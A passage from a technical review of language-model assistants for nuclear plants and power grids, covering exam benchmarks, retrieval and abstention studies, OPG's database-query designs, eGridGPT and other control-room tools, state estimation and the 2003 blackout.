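The closest recent test of stronger models is *NuclearQAv2*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine models 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook, without retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 78.9% correctly and GPT-5.2 78.4%, slightly below the company's downloadable gpt-oss-120B at 79.2%. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the test probably underrates them. The prompts asked for answers with no explanation, which makes calculations harder. An older model, Llama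 3 70B, also wrote many of the questions and their reference answers, and some errors may have survived the manual check.

EPRI measured how much retrieval helps leading models answer questions about the electric power industry. It collected more than 2,100 questions and answers from 94 experts, according to the American Public Power Association. The slides for EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) show that four models scored between 84% and 88% on multiple-choice questions without web search. All four scored 88% with it, so search added between 0 and 4 points. Similarly, retrieval helped Gemma most before it had learned the subject.

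Retrieval therefore adds less on textbook subjects as models improve. This doesn't apply to a plant's internal procedures or today's list of equipment under repair, which aren't in a general model's training data.

With web search, EPRI's models scored between 52% and 67% when they had to write short answers, 21 to 36 points lower than when they could choose from answer options. A model that scores 80% on the NRC papers would probably also score lower on the same questions without the four options, which is how a reactor operator would ask them.

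### What the examination leaves out

The fundamentals papers contain no questions on site-specific regulations, technical specifications or emergency operating procedures. Technical specifications are the binding limits in a plant's license, such as which safety pumps must be available and how long one may be out of service before the plant has to shut down. Suppose a shift supervisor asks whether a crew can take a cooling pump apart this afternoon. A model that passed the examination could explain how the pump works, but to answer the question it would need to know this plant's specifications, the condition of the other pumps and what work is already under way.

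The NRC never accepted the fundamentals examination alone from human candidates either. It also required them to pass a written examination about their particular site and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues limit their claims to generic knowledge and recommend their system only as an aid to a licensed operator, who would still make the decision.

Even on generic knowledge, the best configuration got one question in five wrong, and its errors were unevenly spread. It scored 68% on the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the base model scored less than 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the practice questions covered some of the exam's topics poorly, and warn that a model would not sound less confident on such topics.

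Idaho National Laboratory has tried using language models on technical specifications to help draft requests to change a plant's license. Its *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026) lists the improvements still needed: better document search, checks that the source text is accurate, fewer hallucinations, and more reliance on the retrieved documents instead of the model's own knowledge.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

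An examination rewards guessing, because a blank answer scores nothing and a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. But an adviser at a plant should abstain if the documents don't contain enough to answer the question.

RAFT may have made Gemma worse at this. Gemini had written its explanations from passages found by a different search, so the passages Gemma was given may have lacked facts that the explanations stated. Such examples would teach a model to make claims that its passages don't support. Hwang and colleagues consider this the most likely reason RAFT scored about 2 points below SFT, but they have not yet measured how much the two sets of passages differ. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training that rewards a model for judging whether the passages are sufficient, picking out the evidence, and abstaining when there isn't enough.

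*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them, whether or not that answer is true. In the paper's experiments, retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. When the passages were insufficient, models often answered wrongly, but they were right in 35% to 62% of cases, partly because they had learned the answer in training. A rule that blocked every answer without sufficient passages would therefore have blocked many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead used a small separate program to decide whether to release each answer, based on a sufficiency rating and the model's stated confidence. This raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

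Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also fill gaps in their reference material unless told not to. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission, with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence to the prompt telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

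Even with that instruction, the models overstated the material. Where the material said that most programs require a test score of 6.5, one answer said that the required score is 6.5. A stronger AI judge found overstatements of this kind in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. In a plant procedure, dropping "normally" or "unless" could change what an operator is allowed to do. The pilot had only 30 cases, and its author and the AI judges often disagreed about what counted as overstatement.

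Such an instruction can also lower a model's score. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to answer only from the passages it received. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages. With ordinary retrieval it scored about six points lower than without, because it declined questions it could have answered whenever the search missed. A designer might let the model answer a thermodynamics question from its own knowledge and label the answer accordingly, but abstaining is safer when the question is about a limit in a plant's technical specifications.

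The instruction to abstain gives little protection against false passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four others that did not contain the answer. Small models told to abstain did so reliably when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Contradictions are easier to detect. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every case in which passages contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one source. But a model cannot detect a contradiction if the search returns only an outdated page, as could happen with an old edition of Exelon's standards.

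## Ontario Power Generation: answering from plant records

Many questions at a nuclear plant, such as which repairs are outstanding on a pump or how many spare bearings are in stock, are about records. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs nuclear plants in Canada, keeps these records in databases extended piece by piece over decades. Many of the tables and fields have names that mean little to a newcomer.

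To retrieve a record, someone has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. For example, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM work_orders WHERE equipment = 'SG2'` counts the work orders that list SG2 as the equipment. Language models can write SQL, so staff could ask in ordinary English and let a model write the query. But *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people asking cannot easily check the SQL. A query that counts the wrong thing can return an ordinary-looking number, with no error to alert them.

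Suppose SG2 has one work order with three tasks, and the query joins the orders to a table of tasks. Counting rows gives 3, while counting distinct orders gives 1. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested whether models tell users about such choices. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 204 requests that each left one choice open. The instructions were to state any assumptions and add SQL for other readings. The models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. When they could compute both answers, they returned both in only 15% to 58% of cases. The models could usually compute the missing answer when asked for it directly, so better SQL skills would not fix this.

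### One question through two designs

OPG's data team built and compared two systems. In one, a language model writes the SQL. In the other, the model chooses among functions containing SQL that experts have already approved. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so differences in their answers should come mainly from the design.

One of the team's examples of a typical question is a request for every work request (WR) on 056-SG2 that led to an SDNMDI or a TLOR in the SG bank. SG could stand for steam generator or standby generator, and de Costa and colleagues don't define SDNMDI or TLOR. The steps below come from their paper, but the details of how each system might handle this question are illustrative.

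In the SQL-writing design, the model first works out which tables, fields and conditions the question involves. Software then searches a collection of example queries. If an example matches closely, the model reuses it with the new values. Otherwise it writes a new query, using the examples and the database's schema, which describes its tables and fields. A second model call compares the names in the query with the schema and corrects any that don't exist. The database runs the query, and the model puts the result into a sentence.

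For the 056-SG2 question, the search might find an example that lists the work requests for one piece of equipment. The model would still have to write the condition about SDNMDI and TLOR itself. Suppose it looks for those codes in the field for a request's cause, but the plant records them in the field for consequences. The schema check would accept the query because both fields exist, but the query would probably return nothing.

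In the function design, each function is a small program with fixed SQL and a few blanks, called parameters. A main agent (a language model with its own instructions and tools) receives the question and passes it to a sub-agent for one subject, such as work orders. The sub-agent picks a function and fills in the parameters. Software checks the values and runs the approved SQL. If the result looks wrong, the sub-agent can try another function, or the main agent can try another sub-agent. The system logs every step, so an engineer can see which function produced an answer.

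The main agent might first send the 056-SG2 question to the wrong sub-agent. In an example from de Costa and colleagues, a question about work orders for SG2 may go to the equipment sub-agent because it names a piece of equipment. That sub-agent finds no data, and the main agent has to try again. For the 056-SG2 question, the work-order sub-agent might then call a function with "056-SG2" as the equipment and the two codes as consequences. An expert has already decided which field holds consequences, so the model cannot choose the wrong field. But if no function has a parameter for consequences, the system can only list every work request for 056-SG2 or report that it cannot answer.

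Both designs depend on the model understanding the plant's jargon. For example, staff say "megger the motor" to mean testing its insulation with a Megger-brand instrument. OPG can put definitions in the prompt, but it cannot list every term, and a long glossary distracts the model. Some acronyms also have several meanings, such as SG, which can refer to more than one kind of generator. The master's thesis *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry* (de Costa, 2025) proposes a separate step that detects and expands jargon by combining a language model with deterministic and probabilistic methods. This step would still have to determine which meaning of an acronym applies.

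### A valid request for the wrong equipment

The model sends its function request as JSON, a text format with named fields. A small error, such as a date in an unusual format or text in place of a number, can crash the program. OPG therefore uses Pydantic, a software library that checks every parameter against a schema, which lists the request's fields and the type of value each one accepts. If the request doesn't match the schema, the system prompts the model to try again.

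Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Software turns the schema into grammar rules and uses them to work out which tokens are valid at each point. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(v) if t is valid, and P′(t) = 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all valid tokens v. de Costa and colleagues describe this as the method behind OpenAI's structured output mode, which guarantees that the output fits the schema.

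Suppose a user asks about "SG2", meaning 056-SG2, but the plant also has a 078-SG2. For the start of the equipment field, the model gives "056" a probability of 50%, "078" 30% and "the" 20%. The field must start with three digits, so constrained decoding rules out "the", which raises "056" to 62.5% and "078" to 37.5%. Letting the model write freely and retrying until the format is right would give the same probabilities.

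If the model writes the wrong equipment number, "078", Pydantic still accepts the request because its fields and types are right and the number exists. The approved SQL then runs, and the user gets an accurate list of work requests for the wrong machine. The software could reduce this risk by looking up "SG2" first and prompting the user to choose if it finds two matches. It could also show the full equipment number and name above every answer.

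### Why the automated scores missed the difference

An AI judge scored both systems' answers on three measures, using the evaluation software MLflow.

| Measure | Model writes SQL | Approved functions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| Relevance to the question and the query results | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Faithfulness to the query results | 4.36 | 4.40 |

Experts then graded correctness from 0 to 5. An answer scored 0 if it was completely wrong or didn't address the question, 3 if all its information was correct but too vague to answer the question, and 5 if another expert could have given it. The experts scored the function design "notably higher" on average. Its answers were consistently correct or partly correct, while the SQL-writing design often gave entirely wrong ones.

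The judge missed this because none of its three measures compared the model's answer with the correct one. Suppose the SQL query searches the wrong field and returns no rows, so the model replies that 056-SG2 has no such work requests. That reply is relevant to the question and faithful to the empty result, so it could score 5 on every measure. An expert who knows of four such requests would give it 0. de Costa and colleagues explain that the automated measures reward a model for accurately reporting that it found nothing, and penalize only invented information.

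A common alternative to an AI judge is to run the generated query and compare its result with a reference query's. This would catch the empty list, but it can mark good answers wrong. Xu and colleagues found that 79 questions from BIRD, a standard SQL benchmark, each had two valid readings, but the benchmark accepted only one. Accepting both raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. A utility that builds such a test should first have its experts agree on what each question means.

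### Whether functions would beat SQL elsewhere

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, write better SQL but still have trouble with company databases when they lack the company's own knowledge. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of questions that depend on a company's internal rules and terms, reports a best average accuracy of 6.8% from the question and schema alone, 15.9% with company documents and 21.4% with notes selected by experts. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports that leading systems using GPT-5.2 got 10.8% right on BEAVER, another set of enterprise databases, or 30.1% with hints for every step. The average BEAVER query needs 4.4 tables, and finding them is the main difficulty. At OPG, the expert who writes a function finds the tables in advance, so the model doesn't have to.

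Two other studies differ on how much it helps to keep the model from writing SQL. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Ai (2026) let a model choose only from approved business terms and relationships, and had ordinary code build the query. This system answered 37 of 38 insurance questions correctly on all three attempts, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL directly. But Ai developed the system while looking at the test questions, and gave it business definitions that the other model didn't have.

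*SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) found almost no benefit from functions. On 1,200 questions about an invented company, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 22.25% correctly by writing SQL and 22.58% by choosing from a fixed set of functions. The functions mainly changed how the system failed. Errors rose from 372 to 747, while wrongful refusals to answer fell from 257 to 22. A third version, in which the model filled in a structured request and software wrote the SQL, reached 25.67%.

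The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge built into the functions. OPG's functions cover common uses of its own databases, which probably accounts for much of their advantage. OPG could test this by giving the SQL-writing model the functions' approved queries as examples.

### What the approved functions cost

Experts have to write the functions and update them as the databases change. De Costa and colleagues suggest that a model draft the SQL for each function and an expert check it. Because this check happens once, before anyone uses the query, staff don't have to judge new SQL every time they ask a question.

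The functions cover only the questions that someone expected. The software company dbt found the same problem in a similar system, which let models query only concepts that people had already defined. As Ai recounts, the system answered the test questions that its definitions covered and none of the others. It scored 72.7% overall, compared with 64.5% for SQL written directly by a model. At OPG, the agents also waste time when no function suits a question, because they keep retrying until they reach a limit.

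*Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) describes TeCoD, a system that turns expert-checked queries into templates. When a new question matches a template, constrained decoding forces the model's SQL to follow it. For questions that match no template, an operator could let the model write its own SQL and label the answers as unchecked.

OPG's 2025 system also could not chain functions. Suppose a mechanic asks how many bearings are available for a pump. One function lists the pump's parts and another gives the stock of a part number. The system would have to call the first, find the bearing in the list and pass its part number to the second. The team planned to add a reasoning model to plan these steps. Even with a plan, if the system took the wrong part number from the first step, it would return an accurate stock count for the wrong bearing.

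Adding functions lets the model answer more questions but makes it harder to choose the right function. de Costa and colleagues cite research that found performance declined beyond 20 to 25 functions. They also cite an experiment on models running on small devices, in which cutting the list from 46 functions to 19 improved accuracy and speed. The strongest models of 2026 can probably handle longer lists. OPG divides its functions by subject among sub-agents, which shortens each list but adds the risk of sending a question to the wrong sub-agent.

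### The company's 2026 papers

In July 2026, OPG's team published two papers on related systems. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps staff navigate the maintenance and inventory software. It explains which table stores work requests, what a status field means or which screen to open. The work preceded the function-calling system, although the paper came out later.

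The team added plain descriptions to tables and fields and made acronyms consistent across sources. Before each search, the software expands acronyms in the question but leaves exact identifiers unchanged, so "WR" can become "work request" while "056-SG2" stays as typed. Mercier and colleagues say these additions improved answer quality the most. If a user asks what "hold" means, the assistant asks for context or lists the possible meanings with sources.

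In a pilot, the share of the top five search results that were relevant rose from 56% to 72% over 30 test questions. Median task time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes among nine participants. None of the five measures tested for statistical significance, including search relevance and success without expert help, reached the usual threshold. Participants also worked on the same questions with and without the assistant, so familiarity may explain part of the time saved. Some of the remaining failures involved ambiguous terms, outdated procedures and screens with nearly identical codes.

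The other system searches thousands of pages that OPG has filed with the Ontario Energy Board, its price regulator. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. The first searched once and gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text. The second gave the model a search function that returned about five chunks at a time, so the model could refine its query or open a whole document. In the third, the model plans its research, hands parts of it to sub-agents and writes its own code instead of choosing from a list of functions.

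The team made the last change partly because function descriptions and calls took up too much of the text the model had to process. Code can also combine steps in ways nobody planned for. In the logs, the system made 67 chunk searches and read only seven full documents, and all six runs on the regulatory filings succeeded. De Costa and colleagues have not yet compared the three versions on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the code improved the answers.

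Most users cannot check code written by a model, which is the problem that approved functions were meant to solve. The risk is smaller for answers from regulatory filings, where a reader can open the cited document, than for a count of spare bearings, which has no such document. For plant records, OPG could let the model's code call approved functions but not query the database directly. The code could then look up the pump's parts, followed by the stock of bearings, using only SQL that an expert had reviewed, and the log would show which part number it had used.

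## eGridGPT: answering from live alarms and measurements

Maintenance records like OPG's change over hours or days, but measurements in a grid control room change every few seconds. An answer about a line's loading can be out of date before the operator finishes reading it. A storm can also produce far more alarms than operators can read. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that operators in Texas could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day.

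Choi's group works at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). Earlier in 2024 the group had proposed eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer), an assistant that would read live grid data, suggest actions and test them in a simulation before an operator saw them.

### From an alarm to a tested recommendation

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the process in eleven steps. Suppose an alarm shows that a line is close to its limit, and the operator asks what to do. The language model receives the question together with SCADA measurements, the latest state estimate and the results of contingency analysis. It drafts possible actions, such as lowering the output of one power plant and raising another's. A digital twin simulates each action, and software passes on only the ones that work. The operator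 can then add a complication, such as a failure of communication equipment, and the twin runs again. A final filter removes any action that could do serious harm, such as opening an important line and causing a large outage. The operator reviews the remaining actions and decides what to do.

The proposal also includes safeguards. Utilities would run the model on their own machines, starting from downloadable models such as Llama 3 or Mistral. The developers would test it on the exam NERC sets for human operators. Logs would make each action traceable, and each result would carry a timestamp and a label showing whether it came from eGridGPT or an operator. But the timestamp would not show how old the underlying readings are.

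### What NREL had built by 2026

The 2024 proposal reports only one result, on matching equipment names. Grid operators keep one model of the network for real-time work and another for planning, and the two often use different names for the same equipment. Matching them by hand takes several weeks. Choi and colleagues did it within minutes using Mistral 7B, a small downloadable language model. They used the matches to copy real-time conditions into the planning model, and a simulated event then produced very similar power flows in both network models. They don't report how many matches were correct, and the test didn't involve advising an operator.

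NREL already had a simulator that could serve as the twin. It runs on GE's control-room software, covers 8,387 substations in the western US grid, and can replay years of historical data.

The next tool was SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool). Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from December 2025, shows how it should work. An operator asks it to check the alarms from an event and run simulations. SEA-IT draws on a database of alarms, operating instructions and mitigation measures, and replies with suggestions that the operator can accept or reject:

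- Many substations' lines are down and no measurements are arriving, so restart the communication link?
- Transmission lines are overloading, so rerun the power flow?
- Frequency is falling, so change the generators' output?

The first suggestion affects how much the operator can trust the second. If measurements from those substations have stopped, the reported overloads may be based on the last values received before the link failed, and a new power flow calculation could start from the same values.

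Kroposki lists the fully automated combination of eGridGPT and a digital twin as a next step. In June 2026, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) showed a SEA-IT dashboard with an AI model running on local hardware. Neither presentation names a control room using the system it describes. NLR's web page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, last updated in October 2026, still refers readers to the 2024 proposal and doesn't list SEA-IT among the laboratory's tools. So the full sequence from alarm to tested recommendation is still a proposal, and SEA-IT is still a demonstration.

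CAISO's outage tool has moved from the pilot into production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), an account by the tool's vendor, OATI. Each night the tool analyzes more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes. This is an easier setting than a flood of alarms, because staff have time to check the results before the outages begin.

### aLLarMa and ChatGrid

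EPRI built its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, around a graph database, which stores equipment and the connections between pieces of it. An operator might ask which alarms keep switching on and off near a certain transformer. Singhvi's *Control Center of the Future Challenges and Opportunities* describes how the language model turns the question into a query, the graph returns the matching alarms, and the model writes a short summary of them.

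aLLarMa can run without an internet connection. Shah, Kelly and Tang, in *aLLarMa*, tested it on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card and on a 240-watt desktop machine. EPRI offers a public demonstration, which covers one substation in the version shown in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). The same slides state that the design keeps operational data apart from the model and eliminates hallucinations. That goes too far, because the model still writes the query and still summarizes the result. It could leave an alarm out of the summary, or query the wrong transformer, as OPG's system could with SG2. The demonstration shows the results as a table beside the text, so an operator can at least compare the two.

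ChatGrid, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), also turns questions into database queries and shows the answers on a map. It ran on synthetic data from a grid simulator, so it never had to handle late readings or broken sensors. A newer PNNL system answers questions about extreme temperatures and the grid. In *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events*, Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that all 64 of its test queries were correct. However, these covered only two kinds of question, and the group says it still has to investigate more varied wording.

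### What can get lost between a sensor and the prompt

For a power reading, instruments at a substation measure a line's current and voltage. A small computer there, the remote terminal unit, turns the measurements into numbers and sends them to SCADA, which receives new values every 4 to 10 seconds. State estimation combines these values with a model of how the equipment connects, and typically finishes within 60 seconds. Other software then copies some of the results into the language model's prompt.

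Suppose 240 megawatts (MW) are flowing along line 2 from substation A to substation B at 13:29:50. This might appear in the prompt only as "Line 2: 240".

| Missing detail | How it can get lost | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The database records when the value arrived, not when the sensor measured it. | The model reports an old flow as the current one. |
| Unit | An export drops the column headings. | The model compares 240 MW with a limit of 250 MVA and finds room to spare. |
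| Sign | Substation A counts outgoing power as positive, and B counts incoming power as positive. | The model reports power flowing from B to A. |
| Quality flag | An export copies the number but not the mark "suspect" or "entered by hand". | The model treats a typed-in value as a live measurement. |
| Equipment identity | Two databases use different names for the line. | The model gives the flow on line 3. |

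Confusing MW with MVA could hide an overload. MVA also includes reactive power, which moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. If line 2 carries 100 Mvar of reactive power as well as the 240 MW, its loading is √(240² + 100²) = 260 MVA, which is above the limit of 250. Software that replaces a missing value with zero can cause a similar problem by making a heavily loaded line look empty.

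Some errors can be detected because two readings contradict each other. Choi and colleagues' November 2024 paper includes readings that show a line carrying 58 MW while both breakers connecting it are open. This is physically impossible, so either the flow or the breaker status is wrong. A language model that receives only the flow cannot detect the error.

Names can be far more ambiguous than OPG's SG2. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a GE Vernova assistant used at two gas plants. In the controller Fu and Gabriel studied, RUNG_1 names blocks of control logic in more than 150 places.

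### How state estimation finds errors, and how it misses them

Suppose one line brings power into a junction and two lines take it out. The inflow meter reads 100 MW, and the outflow meters read 60 MW and 55 MW. A junction cannot store energy, so the inflow must equal the total outflow. The outflow readings add up to 115 MW, so at least one meter is wrong.

State estimation usually handles this with weighted least squares. It looks for flows that balance and lie as close as possible to the readings, by minimizing

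J = Σ (reading − estimate)² / σ²

where σ is the typical error of each meter, so that accurate meters count for more. If all three are equally accurate, the best fit divides the gap of 15 equally. It raises the inflow to 105 and lowers the outflows to 55 and 50. The squared differences then add up to 25 + 25 + 25 = 75, whereas changing only the inflow, to 115, would give 225. If the inflow meter's typical error were half that of the others, the best fit would stay closer to its reading, at about 101.7, 53.3 and 48.3.

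Engineers then check whether J is larger than ordinary meter errors would explain. With a typical error of 2 MW, J is 75 / 4 = 18.75. For this junction, ordinary errors would push J above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so something is almost certainly wrong. But each reading is 5 MW from its estimate, so the calculation can't identify the faulty meter. If it is the inflow meter, and the true flows are 115, 60 and 55 MW, the inflow estimate is still 10 MW too low, and both outflow estimates are off by 5 MW even though their meters were correct.

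A second inflow meter reading 114 MW would help. In the new fit, the first meter has the largest difference, at 8.6 MW. Once the software removes it, the remaining readings agree to within 1 MW. Transmission grids have many such extra measurements, and Choi and colleagues report that state estimation on these grids finds a solution about 99.9% of the time, though the solution may be wrong. Local distribution networks have far fewer meters.

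Two meter errors can cancel out in the balance check and leave no mismatch. Suppose the true flows are again 115, 60 and 55, but the inflow meter reads 100 and the second outflow meter reads 40. Since 60 + 40 = 100, J is zero. If the second line's limit is 50 MW, it is overloaded by 5 MW while the screen shows 10 MW to spare. A broken link can also leave no mismatch if SCADA keeps displaying the last values from all three meters, because those values were all correct at the same earlier moment and still balance.

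eGridGPT's digital twin would start from the same readings as the language model, so it would inherit such errors. In a simulated grid, Qianxue Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, found that a simulation check fed false data approved 95% of unsafe requests, while one that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1%.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without electricity. The two governments set up the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) describes how two organizations lost track of the grid's condition without realizing it.

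The first was MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after noon, MISO's state estimator stopped producing acceptable results because its network model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and nobody noticed until about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line had tripped and the model still showed it in service. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04.

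Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled at 14:14. It displayed no error, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. The computers that ran it failed soon afterwards. Technical staff restarted them at 15:08 but didn't check with the control room that alarms were working again.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighboring operators called to ask about lines that their own systems showed as tripped, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms for them. At about 15:42, the staff realized that their alarm system had failed. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron at that point could still have prevented the wider blackout. At 16:06 another major line tripped, and the failure spread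 uncontrollably.

If FirstEnergy had used a language model to summarize its alarms, the summary at 15:35 would have shown no new alarms since 14:14. That would have matched the alarm list, but two of the three lines were already out of service.

### Safeguards for live data

FirstEnergy's operators could have discovered the failure sooner if the system had sent itself a test alarm every minute. The test alarm would have gone through the same software as the real ones, and its absence would have shown by 14:16 that the list was no longer reliable. An assistant could check for the latest test alarm before it summarizes anything.

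Measurements need a similar check. Each value should keep the time the sensor measured it, since a faulty device can repeatedly send an old value with a new arrival time. Software should reject the value after a set period. For a line flow that normally updates every 4 to 10 seconds, the limit might be 30 seconds, while a line's winter rating can stay valid for months. The recommendation should expire too, since an operator may come back to it ten minutes later. At the panel Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson warned that stale data leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

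An assistant also needs a minimum amount of data before it answers. Requiring 95% of readings to be present is not enough, because a network with 1,000 readings would pass even if all ten from one substation were missing. The rule should also require every reading that bears on the question, such as the flows on all lines next to the one an operator wants to switch off. Searches can be incomplete too. Fu and Gabriel's assistant limits how far it traces a plant's control logic and records whether a limit cut the result short.

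Quality flags should reach the operator along with the answer. For the line with open breakers, the assistant could write "58 MW, suspect: both breakers show open". In *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System*, Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava (2026) store the communication delay and a marker for suspected anomalies with each battery measurement, so the software can qualify its assessment when data are late or abnormal. Operators also need to know whether a value is measured or estimated. This will matter more if utilities adopt Choi and colleagues' idea of training a generative model to fill in missing measurements, because its estimates could look exactly like readings.

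If a necessary reading is missing, the assistant should decline to answer and explain why. For example, it could reply that the last flow reading on line 2 is nine minutes old and that someone should call the substation. Fu and Gabriel's assistant declines requests it doesn't support, and asks which block the user means when a short name could refer to several. It also doesn't explain a shutdown from control logic alone, because the logic shows every condition that could have caused the shutdown, and only measurements from that moment can show which one did.

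Communication links often fail in storms, when operators most need help. If a strict rule made the assistant refuse every question with a missing reading, it might give no answers for hours. It could instead answer the parts that don't depend on the missing data, such as which procedure applies, and list what it cannot determine.

### How language models perform on alarm and sensor data

NLR's presentations give no accuracy figures for SEA-IT, so the closest evidence comes from other systems, mostly on simulated data.

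In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could spot false readings itself. They took sets of 68 measurements from a small simulated grid and, in some sets, changed three values by 15%. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20B had to flag any set with a value at least three standard deviations from its average. It caught 12% of the altered sets when given only the raw numbers, and 64.5% when given only the precalculated distances from the average. The rule may explain some of the remaining misses, since a 15% change can fall within a measurement's normal range.

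Further training raised the share of altered sets the model caught to 99%, but more than a quarter of its warnings were then false. The best combination used the language model to select suspicious measurements and a conventional detector to make the decision. It caught 96.5% of the altered sets, and 98% of its warnings were correct. Stronger models would probably do better with the raw numbers, but ordinary software can calculate the distances exactly with very little computation.

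Akhtar and colleagues tested database queries on recorded data from a simulated network connected to real control hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote queries that retrieved the right data for 19 of 20 questions. The query-checking software rejected only 7 of 10 unsafe or unsupported requests. The database was read-only, which limits the damage an unrejected request could do, but the operator could still get an answer to a question the system was not designed for.

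Choi and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that generative AI could locate the source of a problem from SCADA alarms faster and more accurately than human operators, but they did not test this. The nearest test is in *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), which simulated faults in a communication network and compared several ways of identifying the device responsible. A language model was right in 24 of 40 incidents, and in 25 when it could also query a graph of the network. A one-line rule that picks the device with the earliest critical alarm was right in 26. A difference of two incidents is too small to show that the rule is generally better than the model alone, but the result does show that a language model should have to beat a simple rule before an operator pays for it.

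The methods differed most when a whole site lost power. Such a site cannot send an alarm, so methods that ranked only the devices with alarms almost never found it. Two methods that followed the network's connections to silent equipment found it in 100% and 83% of cases. An assistant for a power grid would likewise need a list of the substations that should be reporting to name the ones that had gone silent.

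## Grid-Mind: simulating a grid connection before answering

When a developer asks to connect a power plant or a new load such as a data center, engineers can't measure its effect on the grid because it hasn't been built. Instead, they do a connection impact assessment, adding the project to a computer model of the network and looking for overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and instability. In 2023, power plants and storage projects totaling more than 2,600 gigawatts were waiting in US queues to connect, and the average study time had grown from 2.1 to 5 years, according to figures that Shamseldein (2026) cites in *Grid-Mind*.

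Grid-Mind is a research system from Ain Shams University in Cairo in which a language model runs grid connection studies. Suppose a developer asks whether a 50 MW solar farm can connect at bus 14. The model extracts the bus, the power, the type of project and whether it uses an inverter, which converts power from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. It then chooses from a whitelist of eleven tools, one of which runs the complete assessment. Ordinary software compares the results with fixed limits and decides whether to approve the connection, reject it or mark it as borderline. The model then explains the decision.

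Shamseldein ran the main tests on the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard research model. Nobody updates the model to match a real grid, so it isn't a digital twin.

### Four checks on one request

The assessment starts with a power flow calculation, with the project connected and all equipment in service. The calculation must reach a solution, every voltage must lie between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit (95% to 105% of its nominal value), and no line may exceed its continuous rating. A result very close to a limit counts as borderline.

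Software then runs the N-1 test by removing one element, recalculating the power flow, putting the element back and moving on to the next. The 118-bus network has 186 lines and transformers. Because an outage is an emergency, the limits are looser. Voltage may range from 0.90 to 1.10 per unit, and a line may carry up to 110% of its emergency rating.
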